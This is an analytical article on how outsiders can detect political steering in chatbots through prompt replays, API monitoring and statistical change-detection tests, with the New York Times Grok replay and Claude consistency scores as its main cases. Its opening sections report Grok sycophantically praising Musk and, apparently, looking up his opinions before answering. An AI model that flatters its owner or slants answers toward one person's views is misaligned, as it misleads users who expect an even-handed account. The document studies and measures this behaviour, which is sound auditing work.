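If xAI did retrain Grok on text edited to fit Musk's opinions, Grok might express those opinions without looking them up. Its prompt and visible reasoning could then look ordinary. Outsiders would have to compare its answers with those of an earlier snapshot, and even a clear difference wouldn't show whether xAI had chosen the new data for political reasons.

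### November 2025: Grok praises Musk

In November 2025, Grok's bot on X began to praise Musk extravagantly. It ranked him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, and named him when a user asked for the greatest person in modern history. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it also preferred Musk to the quarterback Peyton Manning in the 1998 American football draft and called him "a better communist than Joseph Stalin". The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter than LeBron* (2025) reports that users had seen such rankings in the week before it was published and that the posts later disappeared.

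Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the bot with their questions. Some surely were trying to get ridiculous answers, especially after the first examples spread. But this doesn't explain the reply about the greatest person in modern history, because that question didn't mention Musk or suggest an answer.

Engadget noted that Grok 4.1 had been released a few days before the praise. New weights are therefore a plausible cause, but xAI had also published new prompt templates for Grok 4.1 on 17 November. If the bot received both at about the same time, the date of the change can't show which caused it. xAI didn't answer Engadget's questions about the episode.

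The praise may have come from the same association between Grok and Musk that led to the searches in July, although nobody has shown this. If so, the July instructions were too narrow to prevent it, because they told Grok not to adopt Musk's stated beliefs but didn't rule out calling him a better athlete than LeBron James. The instructions also may not have applied to the bot on X, which has its own prompt template.

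A tester could give Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 the same questions under both the old and new prompts, then repeat the questions with another billionaire's name in place of Musk's. If Grok also chose Jeff Bezos over Peyton Manning, the model was probably giving whatever answer the question seemed to invite. If it did so only for Musk, comparing the four combinations of model and prompt would show whether that preference came with the new weights, the new instructions or both together.

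## September 2025: old Grok prompts replayed on one model

On 2 September 2025, The New York Times published a test of Grok that apparently kept the model fixed and changed only the system prompt. Reporters sent Grok political questions through the API with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, then compared the answers. They used 41 questions from NORC, an opinion research organisation at the University of Chicago, and collected thousands of responses.

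The results here come from secondary accounts of the Times article, mainly The Decoder's summary, a passage quoted by the statistics site FlowingData, and Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

| System prompt | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Grok would not say whether the left or right had been more violent |
| 6 July | Grok linked the left to more violent incidents |
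| First update after the posts of 8 July | Answers moved sharply left |
| 11 July | Answers moved right on more than half of the questions and left on about a third |
| None | Answers much like those of ChatGPT or Gemini |

The answers that had moved right by 11 July were mostly about government and the economy, and those that had moved left were mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder describes the social answers as still leaning left, but the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, wrote that they "had moved to the left". These are different findings, because an answer can move left and still be right of centre, and the direct quotation is better evidence of what the Times found.

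The question about political violence shows how an edit could change a single answer. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to choose a side "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it was willing to answer and said that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents.

The swing to the left after 8 July may be the most useful result for finding which instruction mattered, because xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line that day. If the next prompt the Times tested differed only in that deletion, the swing shows that the line had been pushing answers to the right.

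But it can't have been the only instruction with that effect. According to The Decoder, the 11 July prompt told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and xAI didn't restore the permission to be politically incorrect until 15 July. That would mean the answers moved right again while the line was still missing. In The Decoder's example, Grok answered on 8 July that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two.

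### How to run a prompt replay

A tester starts with an archive that has the exact text of each prompt and the dates it was in use. xAI publishes its prompts as templates, so the tester has to fill in the blanks and should do it the same way every time. If one version contains today's date and another contains a date in May, the prompts differ by more than xAI's edit.

All the prompts then go to one snapshot of the model, with the same sampling settings and tools. It is best to shuffle the queries for all the prompts together, so that if the provider changes a filter halfway through the test, the change affects every prompt about equally. Each question also needs a new conversation, or Grok's answer on taxes could influence its answer on abortion.

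Survey questions suit this method because they have fixed wording and usually a fixed list of answers. The tester should decide in advance which answers count as left or right and record refusals separately. Free-text answers need blind scoring, as in an ablation.

Each question needs many repetitions. Suppose Grok gives either a left-leaning or a right-leaning answer, and picks the right-leaning one with probability *p*. If the tester asks the question *n* times under each of two prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is

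√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* at 0.5 and 20 repetitions, this is about 16 percentage points. The result on a single question would have to move by about 31 points for the tester to be reasonably confident that the change wasn't due to chance. For the average over 41 such questions, the margin falls to about 5 points. A replay can therefore estimate the overall shift fairly precisely, even though the estimate for any one question remains very uncertain.

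The last step is to measure how much the answers vary when nothing political has changed. The simplest way is to run the same prompt twice and compare the runs as if they came from different prompts. The tester should also try nonpolitical edits, such as adding a sentence about formatting. If a formatting instruction changes a third of the answers, a political instruction that changes half of them is less surprising.

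Without that comparison, the Times's counts are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose 21 of the 41 answers moved right, 14 moved left and six did not change. If each of the 35 that moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen about 31% of the time. Even if the other six had also moved right, making the split 27 to 14, the probability would be about 6%.

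The counts alone are only modest evidence of an overall move to the right. The pattern by subject and the swing left and back within days make chance a much less likely explanation. The size of each movement would be more useful than the number of questions that moved, but the secondary accounts don't include it.

### Details missing from the accounts

The most important missing detail is which model the reporters used. xAI had offered Grok 3 through the API since April 2025 and released Grok 4 on 9 July. According to The Decoder, the reporters recreated older behaviour by applying historical prompts, which suggests they used one model throughout. If they instead ran each prompt on the model from that date, the 11 July results would reflect new weights as well as new instructions.

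The accounts also omit the number of answers per question, the scoring method, the temperature and the treatment of refusals. They leave unclear whether Grok could search during the test, whether the reporters ran any prompt twice to measure ordinary variation, and whether the Times used the prompts for the bot on X or those for xAI's website. The Times may have published some of these details itself.

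Some retellings add errors. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that a July update told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's own posts. None of the prompts Willison examined that month contained such an instruction, so eWeek may have confused an instruction with Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's views. The same article attributes the "MechaHitler" episode to a rogue employee, but xAI gave that explanation for the South Africa replies in May.

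### From the replay to the live bot

If the Times did use one model, its test shows that prompt edits alone can move political answers by this much. Prompt edits could therefore explain a shift of similar size on similar questions, even if xAI hadn't retrained Grok. Before this test, the evidence that the prompt influenced Grok's politics was timing, xAI's admissions and a handful of screenshots.

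The test doesn't show how much of the change users saw in July came from the prompt. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 two days before the 11 July prompt, and the two models may have responded differently to the same instructions. Because the test replayed the prompts on one model, it measured only the effect of changing the prompt.

Real questions to Grok also come with more context than a survey question does. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) collected 41,735 interactions with the bot on X between August and November 2025, containing 142,895 posts, an average of 3.4 each. A NORC question sent through the API gives Grok no earlier posts to agree with, argue against or imitate. The same prompt edit could have a larger effect in a hostile thread, or a smaller one in a thread where users had already posted good evidence.

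Search could change the results too. An instruction to distrust the media probably matters most when Grok has several news articles to choose from, and a replay without search would miss that effect. It would also miss the searches for Musk's opinions that Willison and others found in Grok 4. And no replay of the public archive could include those instructions behind the 8 July posts that xAI never added to the archive.

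A well-known example from the Times's reporting shows how hard it is to interpret a live answer. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

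An overnight change suggests a prompt edit, but Grok might also have found and used Musk's posts. He had complained about the answer publicly, on a site that Grok can search, and had often posted about birth rates. A tester could check by asking the question under the old and new prompts, with search off and then on. If the new prompt produced "low fertility rates" only with search on, the instructions would be at most part of the explanation.

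### Unprompted Grok as a baseline

The Times also put the questions to Grok without a system prompt. The Decoder calls this version "Unprompted Grok" and describes it as a separate product for businesses, presumably the ordinary API. It reports that the answers were much more neutral than the public bot's and similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, and concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice.

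This is a sensible reading of the gap between the prompted and unprompted answers, but it depends on what "neutral" means. eWeek reports that the Times noted studies in which most major chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, lean left. A model that answers like them is typical of chatbots but may still be to the left of the American public. Someone who thinks it is could describe the July prompts as a correction. The replay measures how far the answers moved but doesn't show which answers were fairer.

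The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Compare the 11 July prompt with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The 16 May prompt | How the edits since May changed the answers |
| No system prompt | What the whole prompt adds |
| The same prompt without its political lines | What those lines add |
| ChatGPT or Gemini | How Grok differs from its competitors |
| Survey respondents | How Grok differs from the public |

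The 16 May prompt is a better baseline than no prompt for explaining a change over time. The Grok that users talked to in May already had instructions, including some to be sceptical. If those instructions had already moved its answers away from its unprompted ones, using unprompted Grok as the baseline would mean attributing the whole difference to the July edits.

The unprompted answers are better evidence about the weights. If xAI had trained this model to give strongly right-wing answers, unprompted Grok should have stood out from ChatGPT and Gemini on the same questions, and apparently it didn't. That makes political retraining a less likely explanation for the public bot's slant, at least for the model the Times tested.

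Training could still have played a part that this test would miss. xAI might have trained Grok to respond strongly to phrases such as "politically incorrect", which would have no effect until a prompt included one. xAI may also add its own text to API queries, in which case the "unprompted" Grok also had instructions.

### Why a third of the answers moved left

Musk had complained that Grok was too "woke", so the answers that moved left were presumably not what he wanted. In the passage FlowingData quotes, the Times treats them as a sign that his ability to alter Grok's behaviour is limited. Heise adds that the gap between Grok's answers on different subjects grew, so the instructions evidently did not just move every answer the same distance to the right.

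Part of the pattern could come from Grok hedging less. Suppose a tester scores answers from −1 on the left to +1 on the right and counts refusals as 0, and the opinions Grok does give average +0.4 on the economy and −0.4 on social issues. If a new prompt raises the share of questions it answers from 30% to 80%, its economic score rises from 0.12 to 0.32 and its social score falls from −0.12 to −0.32. Grok would seem to have moved right on the economy and left on social issues, although none of its opinions had changed.

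An instruction not to shy away from controversial claims could easily have this effect, and on at least one question, the one about violence, Grok went from declining to answering. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because unprompted Grok resembled chatbots that tend to lean left, and it's doubtful that it had been holding back right-wing opinions about the economy. Recording refusals separately would show how much of the movement came from hedging.

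Alternatively, Grok may have interpreted the instructions as a request to sound like a libertarian. Distrust of official sources and a taste for provocation fit naturally with opposing government spending, which counts as right-wing, and abortion bans, which counts as left-wing. The answers on discrimination fit this explanation less well, since libertarians often oppose laws against private discrimination.

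According to eWeek, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control" and pointed out that it criticises Musk every day. Grok was hard to control with the instructions xAI published, which were vague. "Politically incorrect" doesn't name a position on abortion or taxes, so the model's position has to come from its training. An instruction to defend a particular position on abortion would very likely have changed the answers on abortion.

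The Times's result is therefore better evidence about the limits of vague instructions than about the limits of prompts in general. A company that wants a consistent ideology can write a longer prompt that covers each subject, but anyone who reads the prompt will see its purpose, an exposure that retraining avoids.

### Repeating the test

To repeat the Times's test, someone would need the same prompts, questions and model, and the model is the main obstacle. The published prompts are still in xAI's repository. The secondary accounts don't list the 41 questions, but a tester could choose similar ones from NORC's surveys.

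xAI retired Grok 3 and the July 2025 snapshot of Grok 4 from its API at noon Pacific time on 15 May 2026, according to its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Requests to the old names still work, but Grok 4.3 now answers them, with reasoning turned off for `grok-3` and set to low for `grok-4-0709`.

The redirect saves developers from changing their code, but it could easily mislead someone repeating the test. A script that requests Grok 3 will run without an error and return plausible political answers from different weights. One clue is that xAI bills these requests at Grok 4.3's prices. *Grok 3 (retired)* reports that the redirect was still in place on 8 September 2026 and that xAI had taken down Grok 3's documentation page.

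Cloud companies that host Grok kept different schedules:

| Host | Grok 3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Retired 15 May 2026 | Retired 15 May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Retired 1 May 2026 | Still available in June 2026, with no retirement date |
| Oracle | Not stated | Deprecated 15 May 2026, with access ending 15 August |

Microsoft may therefore be the last place where an outsider can try the July prompts on Grok 4. It lists the model as version 1, without xAI's date, so a tester would need assurance that the weights match the July 2025 snapshot. Comparing its answers with those from xAI's copy would have been a good check, but xAI has retired that copy. Oracle told customers in *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* to move to a newer model by the August deadline.

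Someone could still replay the old prompts on Grok 4.3, but this would show how those instructions affect newer weights and would not confirm or refute the Times's figures. xAI advertises Grok 4.3 as its best model at following instructions. If that is right, the "politically incorrect" line might have a larger effect than it did in 2025, or Grok 4.3 might follow the accompanying demand for evidence more closely and its answers might shift less.

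### The release of Grok's weights

Downloaded weights would remove this problem, because xAI can't retire a copy on someone else's computer. In August 2025, shortly before the Times published its analysis, Musk announced that Grok 2.5 was open source. He described it as xAI's best model of 2024 and promised that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. The licence allows free use for research but forbids using the model to train other large AI models.

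Musk called the model Grok 2.5, but xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, doesn't use that number and describes the contents as "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* warns against treating Musk's name as evidence of a separate design.

Grok 2 is much more useful for political tests than the Grok-1 weights xAI released in 2024, because the Grok 2 download was trained to hold a conversation, while the Grok-1 weights came from a raw model that only continued text. The Grok 2 files take up about 500 GB, and running them requires eight graphics processors with more than 40 GB of memory each. The download page lists no hosting company that offers the model, so most testers would have to rent the hardware.

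Others could easily repeat a replay on Grok 2 if the tester published the prompts, questions and settings. The settings matter because xAI's suggested launch command compresses the weights to 8 bits, and Rager and colleagues found that compression could bring back political refusals in a retrained DeepSeek model. xAI released neither the base weights nor the training code, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. Outsiders can therefore study how Grok 2 responds to a prompt, but not which stage of training gave it its political views.

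Grok 2 is a poor substitute for the Grok of summer 2025, though, because xAI had moved on to Grok 3 by then. If the 6 July prompt moved Grok 2's answers to the right, the Times's result would seem less likely to be specific to one model. If the prompt had no effect, Grok 2 might simply be worse at following instructions.

Grok 3's weights would be far more useful for this purpose, but xAI doesn't appear to have released them. In February 2026, about when Musk's six months ran out, he answered "Yes" when a user asked whether xAI would make Grok 3 openly available, according to TechBriefly. In July 2026, systems-analysis.ru still listed the model as proprietary. By then, xAI and Microsoft had both withdrawn it from their APIs.

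If xAI releases the Grok 3 weights, a tester could run every published prompt from May to July 2025 on them, with and without saved search results. They could also test the eleven instructions that xAI disclosed after the antisemitic posts. These tests could explain what happened that summer only if xAI gave the dates when the released weights were in service. Its page for Grok 2 gives only a year, which would be too vague for Grok 3 if the update of 4 July 2025 included new weights.

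## 2025: statistical tests that detect a change from the answers alone

When a company publishes neither its prompts nor its weights, an outsider can still save a product's answers and compare them with later ones, but it is hard to tell a real change from random variation.

In February 2025, Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues proposed Prompt Detective, a statistical test for detecting a change from an assistant's answers alone, in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* They wanted to help companies find out whether a competitor had copied their system prompt. Later that year, Kröger and Barkett applied the test to political and religious steering.

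### How Prompt Detective works

As Kröger and Barkett describe it, the procedure has six steps:

1. Ask each of *n* questions *k* times in one period, and do the same in a later period.
2. Run every answer through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Average all the vectors from each period.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, and lower the further apart they point.
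5. For each question, mix the answers from both periods, split them at random into two new groups of *k*, and recalculate the similarity. Repeat this many times.
6. Count how often the shuffled groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. That share is the p-value. If it is below a threshold, usually 0.05, conclude that something changed.

The shuffling works because, if nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which period an answer came from. Shuffling within each question keeps the subjects balanced, so neither group can end up with most of the answers about abortion, for example.

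Suppose a tester asks two questions five times each in May and again in July. Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but the vectors for these answers have only two, with (1, 0) for an answer that favours government action and (0, 1) for one that opposes it.

| | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Favours rent control | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Favours a higher minimum wage | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Average vector | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.7) |

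The cosine similarity of the averages is

(0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) / (√(0.9² + 0.1²) × √(0.3² + 0.7²)) = 0.49

There are 252 ways to split ten answers into two groups of five, so there are 252² = 63,504 ways to shuffle both questions. In 1,302 of these the similarity is 0.49 or lower, which gives a p-value of 1,302 / 63,504 = 0.02. The tester would conclude that the answers had changed. (With more answers there are too many shuffles to list, so the tester takes a random sample of them.)

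Because the test averages over all the questions, it can miss changes in opposite directions. If the answers on rent moved towards government action and the answers on wages moved away from it by the same amount, the two averages would be identical and the test would find nothing. Real vectors also reflect an answer's subject, so opposite movements are unlikely to cancel completely. But in The New York Times's replay, Grok's answers moved right on the economy and left on social issues, so it would be sensible to test each subject separately as well.

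### Results on political instructions

Kröger and Barkett tested the method on pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair was bland, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other added sympathy for one of 20 political controversies or conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and told the model to let this view influence its answers without stating it. The five test questions covered general topics, such as the government's role in reducing economic inequality, and none mentioned the conspiracy theories.

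Some pairs were controls in which both prompts were the same, so any change the test found there was a false alarm. With GPT-4o, the political experiment produced 62 true positives, 1 false positive, 37 true negatives and no false negatives. The other results were similar:

| Experiment | Model | Biased prompts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
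| Political | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Political | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Grok's published prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

At a threshold of 0.05, about two false alarms would be expected in 38 controls, so the error rates look reasonable. The test missed more of the religious prompts, which is a little surprising because they described the belief openly. Some of these prompts may have changed the answers very little. An agnostic assistant, for instance, probably answers questions about religion much as an ordinary one does.

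All 37 detections in the 37 Grok tests were of the same heavy-handed edit, so they don't show how well the method would catch a range of subtler ones. Kröger and Barkett wrote one biased variant of xAI's published Grok 4 prompt by hand, with instructions to favour limited government, traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics". xAI had not used this variant.

Both versions of the prompt also allowed politically incorrect claims, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have detected xAI's addition of that line in July 2025. Comparing the published prompts of 16 May and 6 July would have been more informative. Kröger and Barkett don't report how many times they asked each question, which a tester would need to know to judge the method's cost and sensitivity.

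### Why a positive result doesn't identify the cause

Prompt Detective assumes that the weights stay fixed. This was reasonable in the experiments, where Kröger and Barkett controlled the prompts and used the same model for both sets of answers. In a live product, new weights or a different search engine would also change the vectors, so a low p-value means only that something changed.

The test also reacts to trivial edits. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could cause a detectable shift. If a company corrected the spelling in its prompt, the test could report a change on a set of political questions even though the assistant's politics had stayed the same.

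The p-value also doesn't show whether the answers moved left or right. In the invented example, the direction is obvious only because each vector stood for a position. With real vectors, a tester who gets an alarm still has to score the answers as left or right. This needs no new queries, because the tester has already saved the answers. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing answers with the positions of political parties, but worry that existing methods cost too much to run often and may miss subtle changes in framing.

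Ordinary differences between days can cause false alarms too. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) spent 30 days in September and October 2026 asking chatbots from Anthropic, Google and Mistral to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action on average. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than that, most likely because the order of the questions changed each day.

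Prompt Detective shuffles individual answers, so it would count a consistent difference between two days as a change even if answers normally varied that much from day to day. Vasilyev shuffled whole days instead. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 had reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, so Vasilyev compared those days with 23 others, using all 475,020 ways of choosing six days from 29. Sonnet's comments were about 16% longer on the six days, and it gave a score of zero about twice as often. Shuffling days requires weeks of data, but it tests whether a period was unusual given the product's normal variation between days.

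### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A related group of tests checks whether an API's output has changed, usually without political questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a sample of answers from the API with a reference sample. The reference can come from the published weights for an open-weight model, or from the same API at an earlier date for a closed model.

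Their best test compares pairs of answers to the same question and counts the positions at which both have the same character. If the two samples come from the same distribution, answers should match as often between the samples as within them. The test statistic is

(average match within sample 1) + (average match within sample 2) − 2 × (average match between samples)

This value is close to zero when nothing has changed. With an average of ten answers per question, the test typically caught an altered model about three times in four (its median power was 77.4%). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial Llama endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's API for one model) and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

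Their fine-tuning experiment is the most relevant to politics. They trained a Llama model further on computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. The test detected the training more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. Political retraining could therefore be detectable in answers unrelated to politics, which would help if a company had prepared its model for well-known political questionnaires.

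Later methods made frequent checks much cheaper. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent each API the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first word or part of a word in the reply. These probabilities contain much more information than the reply. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks of a model for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities.

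They monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was in Grok 4 on xAI's API, between July and October 2025. During this period, The New York Times published its replay of Grok's prompts, so anyone repeating such a replay should check that the model stays the same throughout. The Grok 4 change may have been unrelated to politics, because the method also reacts to new hardware and software. The researchers had asked several providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July, and xAI did not reply.

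For APIs that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words were almost tied. At a temperature of zero, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce two different replies produces only one. Near-ties can exaggerate a political shift in a survey, but that sensitivity is useful here because the aim is to notice any change. Over 23 days the method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. In one case, the hosting company Together AI's changelog confirmed that requests for a Mistral model had begun going to an entirely different model.

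None of these methods can tell new weights from an edited prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) groups fine-tuning, hidden prompts and model replacement together as deviations from the model the provider claims to serve. The test by Gao and colleagues covers only the questions in the sample, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used it on unofficial resellers, warns that passing it does not certify that a reseller is serving the right model.

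Making a test ignore harmless changes can also make it miss real ones. *API-TAIL* (2026) sets its alarm threshold high enough to allow for the different temperatures and default system prompts that honest providers choose. With the same allowance, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues had no power to detect a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. API-TAIL's own method did better, but it needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Grok 4. It also treats differences in the default system prompt as harmless, but someone investigating political steering wants to detect them.

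### Monitoring the API and the product side by side

Running tests on the product and on the API without a system prompt can narrow down the cause. The two share the model's weights, at least in principle, but only the product has the consumer prompt and most of the serving layers. The tester asks both the same political questions on the same days:

| API without a prompt | Product | Most likely cause | Other possibilities |
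|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Moved | System prompt or serving layers | New weights in the product only |
| Moved | Moved | Weights | A filter or hidden text added to both, or a prompt edit at the same time |
| Moved | Steady | New weights on the API only | A prompt that hides the effect of new weights |
| Steady | Steady | No change large enough to detect | Changes that cancel out |

Vasilyev's study includes a case where this would have helped. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral answers on Anthropic's website. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14% of the presidential actions a score of zero, meaning no material long-run effect, compared with at most 2.5% normally. The episode ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

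Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 has only one version, dated 24 July, so no documented edit explains the change. Vasilyev doesn't know the cause and didn't test the API. If Opus 5's answers through the API had stayed steady, the likely causes would have been an unpublished prompt edit, a serving layer, or a different model answering on the website. If they had changed on the same five days, new weights or a fault affecting both the API and the website would have been more likely.

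The comparison depends on which model name the tester uses on the API. A dated snapshot is supposed to stay fixed, so its answers will normally look steady even after the company puts new weights in its product. The tester would then wrongly attribute the product's change to a prompt edit. To avoid this, the tester needs an API name that follows the model currently in the product, if the provider offers one.

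A dated snapshot is still useful as a control. If its answers change on the same day as the other models' answers, the tester should suspect the questions, the scoring software or a fault on the provider's side. Such a control might have helped explain why answers from several Claude and GPT models changed together on 3 September 2024.

Even if a tester uses the right model name, the API and the product may run different versions of the weights, as tests from 2026 suggest. The API may also include hidden text, as xAI's may, and an edit to that text could look like retraining.

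New weights can also change the product's answers while the API's political answers stay the same, for example if the new model follows an old line in the product's prompt more closely. The tester can guard against this mistake by also running one of the sensitive tests on the API. If the API's political answers are steady but its replies to "x" have changed, new weights remain a possible cause. If both are steady, a prompt edit or a serving layer becomes much more likely.

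With the sensitive tests, a tester may have to find new near-ties after each change, because the old ones can disappear. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary questions for every model. This makes results from before and after a change easier to compare, and the tester could ask the product the same questions.

A tester can also conclude too quickly that only the product changed. Suppose the product's political score shifts by 10 points and the API's by 5, each with a standard error of 4. Only the product's shift is statistically significant, but the difference between the shifts is 5 points with a standard error of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7, so it could easily be chance. The tester has to test that difference directly. This may take more answers than expected, since Wang and colleagues found that the chatbots' websites were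 slightly less consistent than the APIs when a question was repeated.

### Correcting for repeated tests

A threshold of 0.05 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If a tester runs an independent test every week for a year and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing both the API and the product weekly makes 104 tests a year, so each test would need a p-value below 0.05 / 104, or about 0.0005. Prompt Detective would need many thousands of shuffles per test, because 1,000 shuffles can't estimate such a small probability precisely.

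Testing each question separately produces many more false alarms. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day. At a threshold of 0.05, about 600 of those questions would seem to have changed each day by chance alone. It's better to choose one overall political score in advance and look at individual questions only after that score has moved.

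The Bonferroni correction also makes small changes harder to detect. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer an alternative that lets the tester check the results as often as they like. It works like a series of bets that the model has changed. The tester starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and updates it after each pair of answers:

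new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b′*)) / e^ε

The old and new models' answers to the same question receive scores *b* and *b′*, each from 0 to 1. The function φ is the betting strategy, which a small neural network learns from earlier answers. The tolerance ε sets how large a change the tester will ignore.

If the model hasn't changed by more than the tolerance, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the tester's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units and keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however long the monitoring continues.

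This method also addresses Prompt Detective's sensitivity to trivial edits, because it measures a chosen behaviour and can ignore small changes in it. Richter and colleagues tried it on toxic language and translation, not politics. When they used further training to undo models' safety training, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. A political version would need a reliable way to score each answer on a left-right political scale, as well as answers from the old model, which an outsider would have to collect before the company changes it.

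An alarm can come well after the change that caused it, particularly if the shift is small, so a tester who looks only at the week of the alarm may blame the wrong prompt edit or model release. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for the unknown time when the distribution of results changed. After an alarm, a tester who has saved every answer with its date can estimate when the shift began and compare that date with the company's releases.

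## 2026: assistants tested with and without their product instructions

Anthropic publishes part of Claude's system prompt, so anyone can add the text to API queries and measure its effect. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, did this with Claude Opus 4.7. They asked it about politically opposed subjects, first with no system prompt and then with the passage on political even-handedness from Anthropic's prompt:

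| Claude Opus 4.7 | API, no prompt | API with the passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% | −11.9 |
| Sentiment consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% | +11.5 |
| Average of the two | 51.8% | 51.6% | −0.2 |

The passage changed both scores by more than 11 points in opposite directions, so someone who saw only the average would conclude that it did nothing. These changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because each score comes from 1,000 pairs of answers.

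Replacing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 on the API made less difference. It raised helpfulness consistency by 1.8 points and sentiment consistency by 5.1. On claude.ai, the new model and a new prompt arrived together. Willison noted that Opus 4.7 launched on 16 April 2026 with an updated system prompt, so a change in Claude's political answers that week could have come from either. (If the even-handedness passage was already in the old prompt, its effect would not have been part of that change.)

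### What the two scores measure

The test has 50 pairs of subjects with similar roles on the left and right, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Phan and colleagues asked the model to present each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, each in five different wordings, for a total of 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 graded the answers.

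For sentiment consistency, GPT-5.5 read both answers in a pair and scored the difference in treatment from 0 (no bias) to 2 (frequent or obvious bias). Its instructions listed 38 techniques to look for, such as hedging only the facts that are awkward for one side. For helpfulness consistency, it graded each answer separately, from 0 for a refusal to 2 for an answer that did what the user asked and supported it well. If *b* is the average bias score and *h* the average helpfulness score, the percentages are presumably

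sentiment consistency = 100 × (1 − *b*/2)

helpfulness consistency = 100 × *h*/2

The passage would then have lowered the average bias score from 1.21 to 0.98 and the average helpfulness score from 1.29 to 1.05.

Neither percentage shows whether Claude moved left or right. GPT-5.5 recorded which side each biased pair favoured, but sentiment consistency counts bias towards either side the same way. Helpfulness consistency doesn't compare the two sides, despite its name, so a model that helped fully with every left-wing subject and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped with everything.

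Claude's helpfulness ratings may have fallen largely because it followed the passage's instruction to end persuasive writing by presenting opposing perspectives. Responses lose points under the grading instructions for discussing opposing perspectives at length. Most of the shift was from "fully helpful" to "partially helpful", which fits this explanation.

Anthropic's own test can score the same habit as an improvement, because one of its grades is for acknowledging other points of view. Two audits of the same prompt could therefore find the same change in the answers but report opposite results.

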